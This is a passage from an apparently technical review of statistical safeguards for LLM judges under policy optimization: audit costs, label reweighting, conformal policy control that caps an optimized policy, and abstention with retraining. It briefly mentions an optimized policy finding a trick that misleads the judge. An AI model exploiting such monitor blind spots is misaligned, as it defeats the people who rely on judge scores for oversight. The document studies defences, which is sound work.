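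Landesberg and Narayan estimate that audits add 10 to 20 percent to the initial cost of an evaluation. In their example, the judge scores 25,000 answers from five policies and GPT-5 labels 250 of them, for a total of $4.05. At those prices, auditing the other four policies adds about 11 percent with 50 labels per policy and 43 percent with 200, so the estimate fits only the smaller audits. With human labels, audits would make up a larger share of the total cost, because they would require 200 to 800 labels beyond the original 250.

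The developer can reduce the number of new labels needed by using the weights to decide which outputs to label. Outside the region that the old policy reaches once in 10,000 outputs, the mix of outputs has not changed, so the 500 old labels still apply. The developer can use them to certify the judge there and test it inside the region with new labels. The two tests share the 10 percent chance of failure, which raises the minimum number of clean cases needed from the region from 22 to 29. If the judge fails the test in the region, it can abstain on outputs there and keep its guarantee elsewhere.

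### How long the labels last

Fresh labels go out of date as training continues. The judge may change too, such as when its provider updates the model. The paper therefore recommends repeating the audit with new labels at regular intervals.

Reweighting can keep recent labels useful between audits, provided the invariance assumption still holds. In the tilting example, 500 labels from the original policy are worth less than one label once the KL reaches 3.17 nats. Suppose the developer labels another 500 outputs when the average reward has risen half as far. KL grows with the square of the rise in reward, so the KL between that point and the end of training is a quarter as large, 0.79 nats. The second batch is still worth about 102 labels by then.

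Repeated calibration creates more chances for a mistake. If each of ten independent calibrations has a 10 percent chance of giving a bad threshold, the chance that at least one does is 65 percent. To keep the total at 10 percent, the developer can allow each round a 1 percent chance, which raises the minimum from 22 to 44 clean cases per round.

Human labelling may be too slow for a training run that updates the policy every few minutes. The developer can pause the run, let the judge abstain on outputs too far from the calibration data, or limit how far the policy moves.

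### Limiting the policy

In their protein experiments, Fannjiang and colleagues suggested using the growth of the prediction sets to choose how hard to optimize. But choosing the most aggressive policy that still looks safe favors policies whose risk happens to look lower in the labels than it is. In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) build this choice into the calibration.

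Their method starts from a safe policy p, whose outputs already have labels, and an optimized policy q. Each labelled output has a loss, such as 1 if it breaks a rule and 0 if it doesn't. For a judge, the loss could be 1 when it disagrees with the human. The method deploys a compromise between the two policies:

capped policy(x) ∝ min( q(x), β · p(x) )

A very small β gives back the safe policy, and a very large one gives the optimized policy. The developer finds a value in between as follows:

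1. Start with a small β and weight each labelled output by how much likelier the capped policy is to produce it than the policies that generated the labelled data.
2. Compute the weighted average loss, including one imaginary output that has the largest possible weight and the worst possible loss.
3. Raise β step by step until this average exceeds the risk limit α, and keep the last value that passed.
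4. Draw outputs from the optimized policy. Keep each one whose ratio q/p is at most β, and keep any other with probability β divided by its ratio. Draw again after each rejection.

Suppose the judge accepts everything and disagrees with people on 5 percent of the 500 labelled outputs, regardless of their weights. The weights average one, so the disagreements have a total weight of 25. If c is the largest weight under the capped policy, the average in step 2 is (25 + c)/(500 + c), which stays within 10 percent if c is at most about 28.

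This limit restricts how many outputs can fall in regions that the labels miss. A region that the safe policy reaches once in 10,000 outputs can make up at most 0.28 percent of the capped policy's outputs. Even if the judge is wrong about all of them, the overall disagreement rate rises by less than 0.3 percentage points. With importance weighting alone, half of the optimized policy's outputs could fall in that region.

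### The theorem and its assumptions

Prinster and colleagues prove that the capped policy's average loss is at most

α + max(α, B − α) · ε

where B is the largest possible loss and ε measures stability. It is a limit on how much the chosen β changes on average, in relative terms, when one case in the data replaces another. With α = 0.1 and B = 1, an ε of 0.05 raises the guaranteed limit from 10 to 14.5 percent.

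Stability may be a problem with only 500 labels. In the example above, one extra disagreement on an output with the largest weight would lower the limit on c from about 28 to about 13, so the added term might not be small.

The safe policy must have an average loss of at most α. Here, that means the judge must already meet the disagreement target on the calibration policy's outputs. The theorem also requires *mutual absolute continuity*, meaning each policy can produce everything the other can. Mixing a small share of the safe policy into the optimized one ensures that the optimized policy can produce everything the safe one can. The cap removes any output that the safe policy could never produce.

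The guarantee holds on average over calibration sets, so a developer with an unlucky set can do worse. If the safe policy produces outputs from some region 0.6 percent of the time, there is about a 5 percent chance that none of the 500 labelled outputs comes from that region. With c at 28, the capped policy could then produce such outputs up to 17 percent of the time.

The researchers also run a slightly different procedure from the one in the theorem. When labels come from several rounds, the exact weights require a sum over every ordering of the data. That takes too much computation, so they treat all earlier policies as a single mixture. They also estimate the largest weight from a sample, which can miss a rare output with a larger weight, and use sampling to estimate the constant that makes the capped probabilities sum to one. Each step seems reasonable, but the proof assumes exact weights.

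Finally, the method assumes that the kinds of prompts do not change and that the developer can compute both policies' probabilities accurately, which proved difficult even for the clone in Landesberg and Narayan's study.

### What the experiments tested

Prinster and colleagues' main test of the cap on a language model used an artificial problem that imitates protein design, in which the model designs sequences of 32 symbols. A sequence scores well if it contains four hidden patterns, and it is infeasible if it contains a forbidden pair of neighboring symbols. The safe policy was a model with only 14 million parameters, trained on improvements found by a genetic algorithm. They then optimized it over 20 rounds with direct preference optimization, which they chose because earlier work had found that this method often produces infeasible sequences.

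Without the cap, the share of infeasible sequences soon rose above 80 percent. The cap held it to the chosen limits while scores continued to improve. At limits above 60 percent, the capped policy did slightly better than the uncapped one, probably because it wasted fewer attempts on infeasible sequences.

This is good evidence that a cap can restrain a policy under heavy optimization. But a limit above 60 percent is far above the 10 percent the developer wants for a judge, so the improvement in scores may not carry over. The experiment also had an exact, free test of feasibility, whereas a judge's errors can be found only with human labels.

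In another experiment, a learning system chose which data points to measure next, and the cap kept its violations of an artificial rule at the 20 percent target rate on three datasets. The system's predictions still improved, sometimes more than without the cap.

In the paper's medical question-answering test, the researchers took answers by GPT-3.5-Turbo, already split into separate claims, and removed the claims with low confidence scores. Their method set the confidence threshold to keep the average share of the remaining claims that were false within a limit. It met every limit from 0.5 to 10 percent and kept at least as many true claims as the alternatives. This result supports the method for controlling risk but not the cap on the policy, because the policy that wrote the answers never changed and the calibration and test questions came from random splits of the same dataset.

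### What the cap gives up

One objection to the cap is that it suppresses outputs the old policy rarely wrote, which are the ones a developer optimizes a model to get. How much improvement the cap prevents depends on where the improvement would come from.

For best-of-64, a largest weight of 28 corresponds to a β of about 17. Rejection sampling then keeps 61 percent of the winners. If scores follow a normal distribution, the capped policy loses about 8 percent of the gain in average score. It still has a higher average score than best-of-28, which has the same largest weight, because the cap affects only the most extreme outputs.

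The loss is much greater if half of the new policy's outputs fall in the region that the safe policy reaches once in 10,000 outputs. The cap reduces that share to 0.28 percent. This removes almost all of the benefit if the region contains a new and better way of solving a problem, and almost all of the harm if it contains a trick that misleads the judge. The developer can't tell which it contains without labels from the region.

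The developer can regain some of this benefit by labelling the capped policy's outputs and using that policy as the next safe policy. If the judge is as reliable in the region as elsewhere, the region's share can grow by a factor of about 28 per round, from 0.01 percent to 0.28 percent and then to 7.7 percent. The following round can use the full optimized policy. Reaching that point takes 1,000 new labels, at 500 per round.

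Labelling the uncapped policy's outputs would take fewer labels, since 200 of them would include about 100 from the region. This is better if people can read the outputs before anyone relies on them. Capping is worth the extra labels when the policy has to operate while labels are being collected, or when a bad output does harm before anyone can label it.

### Combining abstention with new labels

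In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) combine abstention with monitoring and retraining for language models that choose from a fixed list of options, such as possible topics for a customer's message. Their tests use new kinds of input, not outputs optimized against a judge, so the results are indirect evidence about the developer's problem.

Their system estimates the risk of each decision and abstains when the risk exceeds a threshold, which it certifies with the same kind of binomial test that *Trust or Escalate* uses. When inputs look unfamiliar, it switches to a stricter threshold. The guarantee covers only settings for which the system has labelled data. The researchers say no such guarantee is possible for unseen shifts, so they measure how often errors exceed the target under those shifts.

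The error rate exceeded a 10 percent target in 4 of 27 tests for a model with 0.6 billion parameters and in 6 of 27 for one with 4 billion. It never exceeded a 5 percent target, but only because the system accepted almost nothing (0 and 1.4 percent of cases). A developer who also required a minimum acceptance rate would have received no certificate.

Detecting a shift without labels helped only partly. In simulations, streams of decisions changed to general-knowledge questions, on which the models made confident mistakes. Switching to a stricter threshold after an alarm reduced the share of streams with too many errors from 98 to 44 percent for the smaller model, but only from 100 to 84 percent for the larger one.

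New labels made a clearer difference in one setting, where models had to identify the purpose of a request or say that none of the options fit. After retraining, the models still accepted no cases under the old thresholds. With a threshold certified on 160 new labels, the smaller model accepted 44.5 percent of cases with 4.5 percent errors, and the larger one 67 percent with 3.5 percent errors. Models retrained by mixing in old examples reached similar acceptance rates with their own new thresholds, which suggests that the labels mattered more than the retraining method.

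Elsewhere, 160 labels were not enough. The models abstained on every banking question. On financial news, the smaller model accepted five cases and got two wrong, and the larger model accepted 22 and got six wrong. The smaller model also had an error rate of 11.6 percent in its original setting, above the 10 percent target. These figures come from one training run per model.

Saeed and colleagues also test each retrained model on 80 new labelled cases and keep the update only if there is good evidence of improvement. This test correctly rejected every update in a control stage where nothing had changed. But it also rejected all three of the larger model's updates for financial news, even though they had improved accuracy on those 80 cases by 2.5 to 7.5 percentage points. Competing methods that kept their updates ended up more accurate on that task. A small labelled sample can therefore prevent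 a useless update but may be too small to confirm a modest improvement.
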